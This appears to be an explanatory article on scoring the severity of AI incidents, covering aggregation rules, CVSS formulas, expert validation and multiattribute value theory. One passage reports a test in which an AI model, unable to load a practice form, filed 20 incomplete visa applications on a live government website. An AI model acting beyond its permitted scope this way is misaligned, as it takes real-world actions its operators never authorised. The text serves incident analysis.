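# Additive and non-linear severity scoring for AI incidents

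## What a severity score combines and what it is for

A severity score is a number, or a named band such as High or Critical, that expresses how bad an event was. People who keep records of AI failures want such scores because someone has to decide which case to open first, and the failures have no natural unit in common. For example, a chatbot might leak medical records, a driverless car might hit a pedestrian, and a trading program might lose a client's savings. The usual method is to rate each kind of harm separately and then combine the ratings by a fixed rule.

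Demand for these scores exceeds supply. In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. The guidance calls for those companies to establish severity scoring for incidents and near misses, and lists "Incident Severity Scores" among its areas for future work.

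### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction contributed to actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, uses similar wording and lists four groups of harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm falls under health, and financial loss under property.

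A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. Sources differ on whether near misses count as incidents, so anyone comparing totals from two databases has to check this first. Perset and Aranda classify them as "hazards" and leave them out of the incident count. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, includes them. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm. Whether an event is a near harm depends on what prevented the damage. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard contained the event. A voice-cloning scam counts when a bank employee steps in just before the victim transfers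 the money, but a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on does not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents, but note that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

The US agencies use another baseline. They define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near miss is an event that threatened to become a control incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's testing of a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa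 applications there over two separate months. The department processed none of them, so the event would rate at or near zero on a scale of actual harm, but Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident.

A software vulnerability is a weakness rather than an event. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* page reproduces the standard definition from the CVE programme, which catalogues known flaws: a weakness in the code of software or hardware that, "when exploited, results in a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The AI Incident Database makes the same distinction for AI. When researchers showed that slight changes to street signs could fool a machine-learning classifier, the database's editors ruled this "not an incident" because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. The distinction matters for scoring because the best-known severity formula, the Common Vulnerability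 Scoring System (CVSS), rates vulnerabilities by what an attacker could do to a computer system. An AI incident score has to rate harm that people have already suffered, often because of the AI system itself rather than an attack on it.

### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad the harm is, regardless of how likely it was. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed framework for assessing AI risk, defines it as the "magnitude or intensity of negative impacts". Risk combines severity with probability. In Perset and Aranda's example, a chemical plant carries more risk in a densely populated area because an explosion there would hurt more people. Worse valves would also raise the risk, by making an explosion more likely.

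An assessor can rate an incident's severity from a good account of that one event, because its probability no longer matters once it has happened. Risk does depend on probability, so estimating it takes much more information. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems concerned and what share of incidents anyone reports. Reports of driverless-car crashes might rise because the cars have become more dangerous, because they drive more miles, or because journalists cover crashes more often. A severe incident therefore does not prove that the risk is high, and a system with no reported incidents may still pose a high risk.

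### From several ratings to one number

An attribute is a kind of harm that an assessor rates separately, and its level is the rating it receives. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents sorts harm into types that could serve as attributes: death, injury, environmental, psychological, economic, reputational, public interest, human rights and a residual category. Assessors use levels because much of the harm is difficult to measure directly. OECD's *Name it to tame it* notes that financial loss and the number of people affected are quantifiable, while reputational harm is harder to count. An assessor can usually rate humiliation as mild or severe even without being able to put a figure on it.

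Convenient as they are, levels normally form an ordinal scale, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Finishing places in a race are ordinal in the same way, since the runner in second place may have lost by a fraction of a second or by ten minutes. Likewise, a level 4 is worse than a level 3, but the numerals don't show how much worse. *AI Harmonics* stays within this limit when it ranks groups of people by how severely AI systems can harm them. Its only formal assumption about the ranks is that each one exceeds the one before.

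An aggregation rule is the formula or table that turns the levels on all attributes into one score. The most common is the weighted sum, in which the assessor multiplies each rating by a fixed weight and adds the results. A plain average is a weighted sum with equal weights. Another possible rule is to use only the worst rating.

These rules differ most in compensation, the degree to which a low rating on one attribute offsets a high rating on another. For example, a pupil who fails mathematics can make up for it in French if only the average mark counts, but not if pupils must pass every subject. Averaging severity ratings lets the absence of one harm offset the presence of another, so an incident that killed people scores lower if it did not also leak their data.

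### Four uses, four requirements

Whether a rule is good enough depends on what people do with the score.

The simplest use of a severity score is to rank cases for attention. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, by Abraham and colleagues' count, and few teams could investigate that many. Ranking requires only the order of the cases, because the investigator opens the same file first whether the top case is twice as bad as the next or fifty times as bad. Mistakes near the top of the list matter much more than mistakes near the bottom, because they change which cases get investigated first.

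A score can also be used to decide whether an incident must be reported, which requires a cut-off. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that any reporting regime should address the boundary between reportable incidents and lower-severity or precursor events, and that voluntary channels generally suit the second group better. Perset and Aranda's draft definition of a "serious AI incident" sets one such boundary. Any one of these harms is enough to meet it: a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. For this purpose, a score must place every case on the correct side of the cut-off, but it doesn't need to rank the cases far above it.

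Severity need not be the only test for escalating an incident. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* sets out a framework that compares harm with a threshold on a five-level scale, but also lets some near misses trigger an alert even though no harm occurred. The paper behind it, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 assess incidents one at a time. A cut-off applied to each incident separately does not require adding incidents together.

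Tracking harm over time does require adding scores, which is a much harder requirement for a scale to meet. Suppose one month has ten incidents that each score 1 and the next has two that each score 5. Both months total 10, but they are equally bad only if a 5 is five times as bad as a 1, which an ordinal scale cannot establish. Totals therefore require scores that are amounts, meaning numbers with meaningful ratios. Abraham and colleagues add severity weights into a monthly series of this kind in an appendix. Even with perfect weights, such a series would change with the number of systems in use and with reporting habits, so it would track recorded harm rather than risk.

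The last use is defining what a forecast is about. Nobody can answer "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" until someone defines a catastrophe in terms that the people who later settle the question can check. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has a threshold of 100 deaths "and/or" $1 billion of economic damage in 2021 dollars. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes a similar question from the prediction market Manifold, where the threshold is $1 billion of damage and each death counts as $10 million.

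Although a hundred deaths at $10 million each come to $1 billion, the two questions can resolve differently on the same facts, because Manifold's rule adds different kinds of harm together and Metaculus' does not. Leaving aside each question's other conditions, an event with 60 deaths and $500 million of damage would total $1.1 billion under Manifold's rule ($600 million for the deaths plus $500 million for the damage), so the answer would be yes. Under Metaculus' wording, the same event would reach neither the death threshold nor the damage threshold, so the answer would be no.

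### Five incidents and a problem

The same thing happens with ratings, and it is easiest to see in small invented cases like the five incidents below. Each is rated from 0 (none) to 5 (catastrophic) on four attributes, where 2 means mild harm. Real scales are larger but have the same structure. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, for example, has 13 categories of harm with five levels each.

| Incident | Invented story | Physical | Financial | Rights and privacy | Psychological |
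|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An AI dosing system sends a wrong setting to infusion pumps across a hospital network, and 200 patients die. | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A home assistant overheats appliances and shares recordings, leaving some customers with minor burns, small repair bills, a loss of privacy and a few anxious weeks. | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | A fraud-detection model wrongly stops benefit payments to several thousand people, some of whom go without medicine, fall into debt and get no hearing. | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
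| D | A driverless lorry enters a closed lane, kills three road workers and wrecks a van. | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | A trading agent runs a faulty strategy overnight and destroys $40 billion of pension savings. | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the other columns are artificial, since two hundred deaths in a hospital network would also bring lawsuits and grief, and a real assessor would rate both. Leaving those columns at zero makes it easier to see how the aggregation rule affects the score.

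Now take the equal-weight average, adding the four ratings and dividing by four:

| Incident | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| C | (3 + 3 + 3 + 0) / 4 | 2.25 |
| B | (2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 | 2.0 |
| A | (5 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 1.25 |
| D | (4 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 1.25 |
| E | (0 + 5 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 1.25 |

Both catastrophes rank below the home assistant, which did mild harm of every kind. The average also gives A and D the same score, because the physical rating for three deaths is only one level below the rating for 200, and a wrecked van offsets that difference.

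These scores cause problems in all four uses. An investigator working down the list reaches the burns and repair bills before the hospital deaths. A regulator who sets the reporting threshold at 2.0 receives reports of B and C but not of A, D or E. Yet A and D would meet the OECD paper's draft definition of a serious incident through their deaths alone, and E would meet it through the scale of its financial loss. In a monthly series, a month with one B and one C totals 4.25, which is higher than the 3.75 for a month with three hospital disasters like A. A forecast question about "an incident scoring at least 2" would still be open after A had happened.

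Almost nobody would defend this ranking, but the fault could lie in the addition or in the numbers being added. Perhaps mild harms of several kinds should never outrank mass death, in which case the rule allows too much compensation and needs replacing. But the 5 in A's first column began as a label for "catastrophic", and the average treats it as an amount, as if 200 deaths were two and a half times as bad as some minor burns. If we enter 50 for a level 5 and keep the same formula, A and E rise to 12.5, far above everything else. D stays at 1.25, below the home assistant, unless we also raise the value of a 4.

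## How CVSS turns ratings into a score

The maintainers of CVSS have twice chosen the numbers and the rule that combines them, and the two methods are quite different. FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns CVSS, and a volunteer committee, the CVSS Special Interest Group, maintains it. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10, and newer schemes such as OWASP's AIVSS, a score for AI agents, build on them.

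CVSS version 3.1, which dates from 2019, uses addition only at the very end, after other operations have largely determined the score. People nevertheless often describe CVSS as a weighted sum.

### The version 3.1 base score, step by step

An analyst first chooses a value for each of eight attributes, which CVSS calls metrics. Four describe how hard the attack is: how close the attacker must get (attack vector), whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control (attack complexity), what access rights the attacker needs beforehand (privileges required), and whether someone else has to act first, for instance by installing a program (user interaction). Three describe the damage: how much information the attacker can read (confidentiality), how much the attacker can alter (integrity), and how far the attacker can shut the system down (availability). The last metric, scope,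 records whether the damage can cross a security boundary into other systems.

The formula then replaces each value with a constant:

| Metric | Constants |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network 0.85, Adjacent network 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User interaction | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (each) | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

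The three damage constants, C, I and A, go into an impact sub-score:

impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

This is a complement product, in which each bracket can be read as the part that stays intact. One High leaves 0.44 intact, two leave 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.19, and three leave about 0.09. The first High therefore raises the sub-score by 0.56, the second by 0.25 and the third by only 0.11. If scope is unchanged, the impact is the sub-score multiplied by 6.42.

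Exploitability is a plain product:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Because these factors multiply, an obstacle to an attack lowers exploitability by the same proportion whatever the other values are. For example, if an attack needs a user's help, its exploitability is about 27% lower than it would otherwise be.

Only now does the formula add anything:

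base score = Roundup(the smaller of impact + exploitability and 10)

Roundup moves any extra fraction up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 while 4.00 stays at 4.0. Many systems compute 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, which a simple program would round up to 0.4, so FIRST supplies a procedure that rounds using whole numbers. The one exception to the addition is that a flaw with zero impact scores zero, however easy it is to exploit. Without that rule, a flaw that anyone could exploit to no effect would score 3.9.

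A flaw with changed scope gets a different impact equation, 7.52 × (sub-score − 0.029) − 3.25 × (sub-score − 0.02)^15, and larger constants for Low and High privileges (0.68 and 0.50). For these flaws, the formula also multiplies the final sum by 1.08. The cap at 10 matters only for them, because the largest sum with unchanged scope is 9.76.

The "weighted sum" label may be left over from version 2. A comment in the source code of Greenbone, which makes vulnerability scanners, gives that version's equation as (0.6 × impact + 0.4 × exploitability − 1.5) multiplied by a function of the impact. This looks like a weighted sum of two parts, although the impact part was already a complement product in version 2.

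### One total loss against three partial ones

Take a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network, with low complexity, no privileges, no user action and unchanged scope. Exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887, the highest possible value. The score depends only on the damage:

| Damage | Impact sub-score | Impact | Sum | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Highs | 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915 | 5.873 | 9.760 | 9.8 | Critical |
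| One High, two Nones | 1 − 0.44 = 0.560 | 3.595 | 7.482 | 7.5 | High |
| Three Lows | 1 − 0.78³ = 0.525 | 3.373 | 7.260 | 7.3 | High |

Unlike a sum, the complement product gives a single extreme rating some protection from being outranked by several milder ones. It scores one total loss (High, 0.56) above three partial losses (Low, 0.22 each), whereas adding the same constants would put the three Lows ahead, at 0.66.

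The margin is thin, though. If Low were worth 0.24 instead of 0.22, both flaws would score 7.5. If there were a fourth kind of damage, also rated Low, the sub-score would rise to 0.63 and the order would flip. That can't happen in CVSS, which has only three impact metrics, but an incident score that used the same formula with a dozen categories of harm would quickly run into the problem. Anyone who sorts by band rather than score already sees no difference between the two flaws, since every score from 7.0 to 8.9 counts as High.

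The final addition also lets a difficult attack offset severe damage. If an attacker must physically touch the machine but can then cause total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, exploitability falls to 0.915 and the score to 6.8. That is Medium, and lower than the 7.3 for partial loss of all three over a network. The lower score is defensible for a vulnerability, because far fewer people can reach the machine, but it makes little sense for an incident that has already happened.

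The cap removes distinctions between the highest scores. With changed scope, the easiest network attack scores 10.4 before the cap if confidentiality and integrity are High and availability is None, and 10.7 if all three are High, but the cap reduces both to 10.0.

The rating scale also limits the score. Its top level, High, means a total loss, or a partial one with direct and serious consequences, for the affected component. FIRST puts the number of customers, monetary losses and threats to life or property outside the scope of CVSS. A flaw that lets an attacker change every setting on an infusion pump therefore gets the same High for integrity as one that lets an attacker change every file in a photo archive, and no aggregation rule can recover that difference in harm from the ratings.

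### Where the constants came from

The version 3.1 specification doesn't explain why High is 0.56, or why one term has an exponent of 15. Both numbers result from how the committee made the formula, which Mell, Spring and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (2022), a report for NIST.

Between 2014 and 2015, committee members recorded the metric values for a set of real flaws and graded each flaw as Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High or Critical. They then hired mathematicians (from Deloitte & Touche, according to FIRST) to find a formula that would score every graded flaw in the right band. Because there were five grades but only four bands, the mathematicians could place a MedLow flaw in either Low or Medium, and a MedHigh flaw in either Medium or High.

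The committee couldn't find a formula that fitted every grade. Adjusting a constant to fix one misfit tended to cause worse ones elsewhere, so the committee accepted scores up to 0.5 points outside the intended band. In FIRST's example, a combination that should rate High may score anywhere from 6.6 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical).

The constants are thus whatever numbers made the formula reproduce the experts' grades. A High loss has a constant of 0.56 and a Low loss 0.22, but nobody judged a High loss to be about two and a half times as bad as a Low one.

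Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University objected to the whole procedure. In their view, as Mell and colleagues summarise it, the metric values are ordinal, but the formula treats them as amounts without justification. Assigning numbers also sets how much a loss of confidentiality, for example, counts relative to the complexity of an attack, though the two have no common unit. In *Time to Change the CVSS?*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) compared the result to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6", and complained that outsiders could see little of how the committee had made the formula. One of these critics, Art Manion, had listed himself as a CVSS contributor and committee member in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017), a talk on the system's problems.

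### Testing the formula against its maintainers

The NIST report is partly a reply to this criticism, and its second author, Jonathan Spring, is also the lead author of the critique. Mell and colleagues concede most of the point, agreeing that "such math is invalid in most cases" and that the formula is not understandable. But they argue that people mostly use CVSS to rank flaws, and that for this purpose the formula can be treated as a black box and only the resulting ranking needs to be checked.

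They checked it with 66 of the 2,496 combinations of metric values that have some impact. These 66 covered 90% of the 73,446 flaws with version 3.1 scores in the US National Vulnerability Database in January 2021. The most common combination, with 9,979 flaws, was the 9.8 case above, so sorting the whole database by score would have left thousands of flaws tied near the top.

Twelve committee members, including Spring, then judged the combinations in pairs. A program showed two at a time, and the expert rated the first as much less severe than the second, less severe, equally severe, more severe or much more severe. The program placed each new combination in the list by having the expert compare it with one near the middle, then with one near the middle of the remaining half, and so on. The experts therefore didn't have to judge all 2,145 possible pairs, but the job still took them three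 and a half hours on average. Mell and colleagues told them to rely on their own opinion, not on existing CVSS scores.

On average, two experts' lists conflicted on 22.5% of pairs and ranked 14.4% of pairs in opposite orders. One list looked like the reverse of everyone else's because the expert had answered every question backwards. Mell and colleagues checked with that expert and then flipped the list.

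A voting procedure merged the twelve lists. It took opposing votes as evidence that two combinations were about equal, processed the clearest agreements first, and dropped 130 later verdicts that contradicted earlier ones. This produced a ranking of 16 groups, with all combinations in a group treated as equally severe.

To compare this ranking with CVSS, Mell and colleagues looked for the scores that fit the ranking and were as close as possible to the real CVSS scores. In the simplest version, every member of a group received the median of the group's CVSS scores, adjusted only if the ranking required it. The real scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average when the search minimised the average distance, and by at most 0.40 points when it minimised the maximum. A single search gives an average of 0.17 and a maximum of 0.40. When they left out one expert at a time, the maximum distance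 averaged 0.52. Of the 66 combinations, 65 were in the right band, and the exception scored 6.8 where the experts' ranking implied 7.2.

This is good evidence that the formula reproduces its maintainers' opinion for the common types of flaw, but weaker evidence for anything beyond that. The comparison scores start from the CVSS scores, so the 0.13 means that the CVSS scores would have to move only slightly to fit the experts' order and their "much more severe" verdicts. A small distance doesn't show that a flaw scoring 9 is three times as bad as one scoring 3. It also doesn't validate fine distinctions such as the 0.2 points between one High and three Lows, which is half the largest error.

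The test also used no data on real damage, such as money lost or hours of disruption. If the experts share a mistaken belief about which flaws do the most harm, a formula that matches their judgments perfectly will repeat the mistake. The experts also belonged to the group that maintains the scores, and it is hard to set aside a system one works with, even when told to. Nobody has formally tested the formula on the other 2,430 combinations.

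### Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a table

Mell and colleagues ask why CVSS doesn't look up expert grades directly if its formula exists only to imitate them. They answer that experts had graded only some of the combinations of ratings, and the formula extended those grades to the rest.

Version 4.0, released in November 2023, avoids this problem by grouping combinations of ratings so that experts can cover them all. With the optional metrics for current threats and local conditions, it allows about 15 million combinations but only 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0. Many combinations must therefore share a score, and no group of volunteers could rank all 15 million. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the committee therefore sorted them into 270 sets and had experts compare the sets. Every possible flaw now has a score based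 on expert comparisons of its set, whereas under the old method experts graded only a sample.

The 270 comes from multiplying the levels of five subgroups of metrics, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the official specification, sets out:

| Subgroup | Levels |
|---|---|
| Attack vector, privileges and user interaction | 3 |
| Attack complexity and attack requirements | 2 |
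| Damage to the vulnerable system, with how much the user depends on it | 5 |
| Damage to other systems | 3 |
| Whether anyone has exploited the flaw or published a way to do so | 3 |

The committee ordered the sets using Elo, the method that ranks chess players from their game results. A set earned a win each time an expert judged it more severe than another. The gap in points between two sets predicts how often an expert would call the higher-scoring one more severe. FIRST reports that different configurations of the method gave similar results.

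An Elo gap measures how reliably experts agree on which set is worse, not how much worse it is. If every expert thinks one set is very slightly worse than another, the gap will be large. So the new method removes the arithmetic on ordinal ratings that Spring and colleagues criticized, but its scores are still not amounts that can be added up across incidents.

Next, the committee had to divide the ordered list into Low, Medium, High and Critical. It asked its more than 30 members to mark the three boundaries, but only five did, and the committee averaged their answers. A clustering program then merged neighbouring sets with similar Elo points until each band had no more groups than available scores. Critical, for instance, has only eleven scores, from 9.0 to 10.0.

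A flaw's score now starts from the table. The worst combination in a set gets the set's listed score, and interpolation gives the others slightly lower scores. Suppose a set's score is 8.0, and the next set down in one subgroup scores 7.0. If a flaw is halfway between the top and bottom of its set in that subgroup, the subgroup contributes half the one-point gap, or 0.5. If the flaw is at the top in the other four subgroups, they contribute nothing. The average of the five contributions is 0.1, which is subtracted from 8.0 to give a score of 7.9. The committee wanted any change in a metric to move the score a little, but by no more than the experts' uncertainty about the order.

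Within the subgroup for damage to the vulnerable system, the table also ranks by rule any flaw with at least one High (a total loss) at a more severe level than a flaw with three Lows (partial losses). In version 3.1, that order depended on the second decimal place of a constant.

Version 4.0 can also express judgements that the old formula couldn't. Version 3.1 gives confidentiality, integrity and availability identical constants, so swapping their ratings never changes the base score. In version 4.0, High ratings for confidentiality and integrity reach the top level, but High ratings for integrity and availability do not.

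If a flaw could physically injure someone, the organisation using the product can also rate the damage to another system as "Safety", which is above High. This puts the flaw at the most severe level of that subgroup, whatever its other ratings there. Only the organisation using the product can add this rating. FIRST notes that the subgroup can't get above its middle level in the base score that a vendor normally publishes. A hospital could therefore raise the score for its infusion pumps, but the published base score would not show the change.

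The National Vulnerability Database now supports version 4.0. Carnegie Mellon's vulnerability team, CERT/CC, has its own implementation, which uses a decision table to convert the subgroup levels into a band without producing a numerical score.

### Severity as a stand-in for risk

Spring and colleagues also complained that organisations treat a CVSS base score, which describes how severe a flaw is, as the risk they face, and patch the highest-scoring flaws first. The maintainers accept that severity and risk differ. Version 3.1 made the distinction explicit, as INCIBE-CERT noted in *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, a guide from Spain's cybersecurity institute. Version 4.0 also requires a score's label to show which metrics went into it: CVSS-B for the base metrics alone, and CVSS-BTE when the user has added threat and environmental data. FIRST considers a CVSS-BTE score "much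 closer to" risk.

CVSS separates severity from likelihood less cleanly than this reply suggests. FIRST justifies the higher constant for network attacks by arguing that more people could carry them out than could reach the machine in person. This means the base score partly reflects how likely an attack is. CVSS severity is therefore broader than incident severity, and only the impact half of the formula has a direct counterpart in an incident score.

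The critics also built an alternative, SSVC, which uses decision trees to reach a recommended action instead of a number (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021, *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*). In CISA's version, the recommendation depends on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how much control an attacker would gain, whether attackers could automate the attack, and how it would affect the organisation's mission and the public's well-being. The four possible recommendations are Track, Track*, Attend and Act.

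The last of those questions uses a small table to combine two ratings. A flaw can have minimal, supporting or essential importance for the mission, and minimal, material or irreversible effects on well-being. The result always matches the worse of the two ratings. At this step, irreversible harm to people gives High, and a minimal mission rating cannot offset it.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compares four rating systems on the same 600 flaws, which Microsoft disclosed in its monthly updates over four months. The systems are CVSS, SSVC, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and the Exploitability Index, which combines a neural network's analysis of the flaw's description with the product's history of exploited flaws.

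The four systems showed very low correlation and agreement, and they produced different lists of the most urgent flaws. Sorting by band didn't help much, because so many flaws fell into the same few bands. The disagreement also didn't follow any general pattern by type of weakness.

Some disagreement between these systems is expected, because a probability of attack, a recommended action and a severity rating are different kinds of output. Two systems can disagree without either being wrong, but an organisation can't swap one for another and expect to fix roughly the same flaws first.

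Koscinski and colleagues also looked at flaws that CISA later listed as known to be exploited. EPSS had given fewer than 20% of them a probability above 50% at any point before they were listed. They consider this a failure of prediction. That seems a bit harsh, because a well-calibrated forecast of a rare event within 30 days should seldom exceed 50%. CVSS, by contrast, tended to give higher scores to the flaws that attackers later exploited.

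That result is tied to real events, unlike the NIST test, but it concerns whether an attack happened, not how much damage it did. Attackers presumably prefer easy targets, and the exploitability half of the formula gives those targets higher scores. The result could therefore hold even if the impact half, which an incident score would borrow, ranked damage badly.

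## Setting the levels and weights of a weighted sum

The CVSS committee picked constants that would reproduce its experts' grades. Decision analysis, the study of choices between options that differ in several respects, starts a step earlier, with the question of whether people's judgements about harm fit a sum at all. If they do, an analyst can find the numbers by questioning the person who makes the judgements. The score then has this form:

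badness = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + w₃ × v₃ + ...

Each v comes from a value function, which assigns each level of one harm a badness score from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst level on the scale). The weights, w, add up to 1.

### When harms can be added

A sum can rank incidents correctly only under mutual preferential independence, which means that trade-offs between any of the harms do not depend on the levels of the others. An assessor can test this on two harms at a time. For example, the assessor can ask people whether an AI failure is worse if it costs its victims their savings or if it leaves them with months of anxiety, then add the same third harm to both cases and ask again. If the third harm is a leak of the victims' email addresses, most people would presumably give the same answer, and the pair passes. But if it is a serious injury in a country where patients pay for their own treatment,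 someone who first thought the anxiety was worse might now think the lost savings are worse, because the victims can no longer afford care. The pair then fails, and no weights can make a sum reproduce both answers.

With three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if this condition holds, as Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain. They cite Gérard Debreu's work of 1960 and the 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. (With only two attributes, a different condition takes its place.)

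However, this result only guarantees that the scores rank incidents in the right order. For the scores to measure how much worse one incident is than another, the harms must also satisfy difference independence, a condition from *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Sarin, 1979). Under difference independence, raising one harm from one level to another makes an incident worse by the same amount whatever the levels of the other harms. The assessor therefore has to ask, for example, whether a financial loss of $5,000 makes an incident worse by the same amount with or without a breach of rights.

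The severity of each harm is probably independent of the others if they fall on different people. For example, a bank's trading loss is no worse because the same software also leaked a stranger's address. The harms in Incident C, where a fraud-detection model wrongly stopped benefit payments, are probably not independent, because losing the right to a hearing matters more to someone who has also lost their rent money.

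A weighted sum also fails to measure total harm when it rates the number of victims separately from the harm to each one, because total harm is the product of the two. If the harm per person rises from 1 unit to 5, the total rises by 40 units with ten victims and by 40,000 units with ten thousand, but the weighted sum rises by the same amount in both cases. A sum can still rank such incidents correctly if its levels are logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. However, adding up those scores over a year would not give the year's total harm.

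Dyer and Sarin's theory also requires difference consistency, the basic condition that anyone who judges one incident worse than another also judges the step from no harm to the worse incident to be larger. If the levels of the other harms can change the size of a step in one harm, but never which of two steps is larger, the formula can be multiplicative or additive.

Smith and Dyer complain that many analysts check only preferential independence and then ask questions that assume difference independence. In their example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a function of yearly consumption. This person's trade-offs satisfy preferential independence. The person would naturally say that 0.6 is halfway between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1. But the additive function that ranks this person's options correctly uses logarithms, which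 put the halfway point at the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45. An analyst who enters 0.6 may rank the options wrongly. To get 0.45, the analyst would have to ask how many years of life the person would give up for each improvement in quality (40 years, in this example), and almost nobody does that in practice.

Some economists distrust questions about the size of a step, because no choice a person could make corresponds to the answer. Smith first argued for pricing each harm in money, which seems to avoid the problem. Dyer replied that the usual way of pricing harms still assumes both independence conditions and treats every extra dollar as equally valuable. The Manifold question's price of $10 million per death relies on the same assumptions. It treats the fortieth billion dollars lost as exactly as bad as the first, and a death as adding the same amount whatever else has happened.

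### Completed incidents and possible ones

A value function is enough for a completed incident, because the outcome is certain and the assessor only has to judge how bad it was. For a possible incident, the assessor has to compare gambles, which requires a utility function because people's attitudes to risk affect the comparison. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* distinguishes utility functions, which analysts obtain from choices among gambles, from value functions, which they obtain from judgements about strength of preference.

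Adding utilities requires its own condition, additive independence, which *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* defines as indifference between certain pairs of gambles. The course notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* give the test for two attributes, which is easy to apply to AI harms. Suppose a hospital has two plans for introducing an AI system. Under the first, a coin toss decides whether a fatal dosing error and a huge leak of patient records both happen or neither does. Under the second, exactly one of them happens, and the coin decides which. Each harm has a 50% chance under both plans, so an assessor with additive utilities must be indifferent between the plans.

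If the harms were a scratched trolley and one leaked email address, most assessors would probably be indifferent between the plans. With the deaths and the huge leak, an assessor might prefer the second plan, reasoning that the hospital could cope with one crisis but not two.

Additive independence can fail even when the harms don't affect each other. Suppose each harm counts as 50 units of badness and both together count as 100. One plan has an even chance of causing both harms or neither, and a second plan is certain to cause exactly one. Both plans average 50 units, but a cautious assessor will choose the second to avoid any chance of 100. This assessor's utilities are not additive even though their values are, so weights that work for past incidents may be wrong for a risk assessment.

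### Swing weighting on the four harms

If the conditions hold, the assessor first sets the levels for each harm. They pick the outcome half as bad as the worst one on the scale, then the outcome halfway between that and no harm, and so on until every level has a value. The steps between levels need not be equal.

The weights then have to make units on different scales comparable, so they depend on the range each scale covers. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, illustrate this with a choice of flats. Suppose you value a $20 cut in rent as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. If the cut is worth 10 points on a 100-point rent scale and the shorter journey is worth 50 points on the distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance. But if the distance scale runs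 only from 15 miles to 5, the same change is worth the full 100 points, and rent needs ten times the weight. The weights differ even though your preferences are the same, so a statement such as "rent counts five times as much as distance" is meaningless without the ranges.

Swing weighting builds the ranges into the question. For the four harms in the example, it goes like this:

1. Define level 0 and level 5 of each harm in concrete terms.
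2. Imagine an incident with every harm at 0. Decide which single harm would make it worst if that harm alone swung up to 5, and give that swing 100 points.
3. Give each of the other swings points in proportion. A swing that is half as bad gets 50.
4. Divide each number of points by the total.

One assessor's answers might be:

| Harm | Swing from level 0 to level 5 | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
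| Physical | Nobody hurt → 200 deaths | 100 | 0.50 |
| Financial | No loss → $40 billion of savings lost | 50 | 0.25 |
| Rights and privacy | No breach → a whole country's medical records published | 30 | 0.15 |
| Psychological | No distress → lasting mental illness in 10,000 people | 20 | 0.10 |

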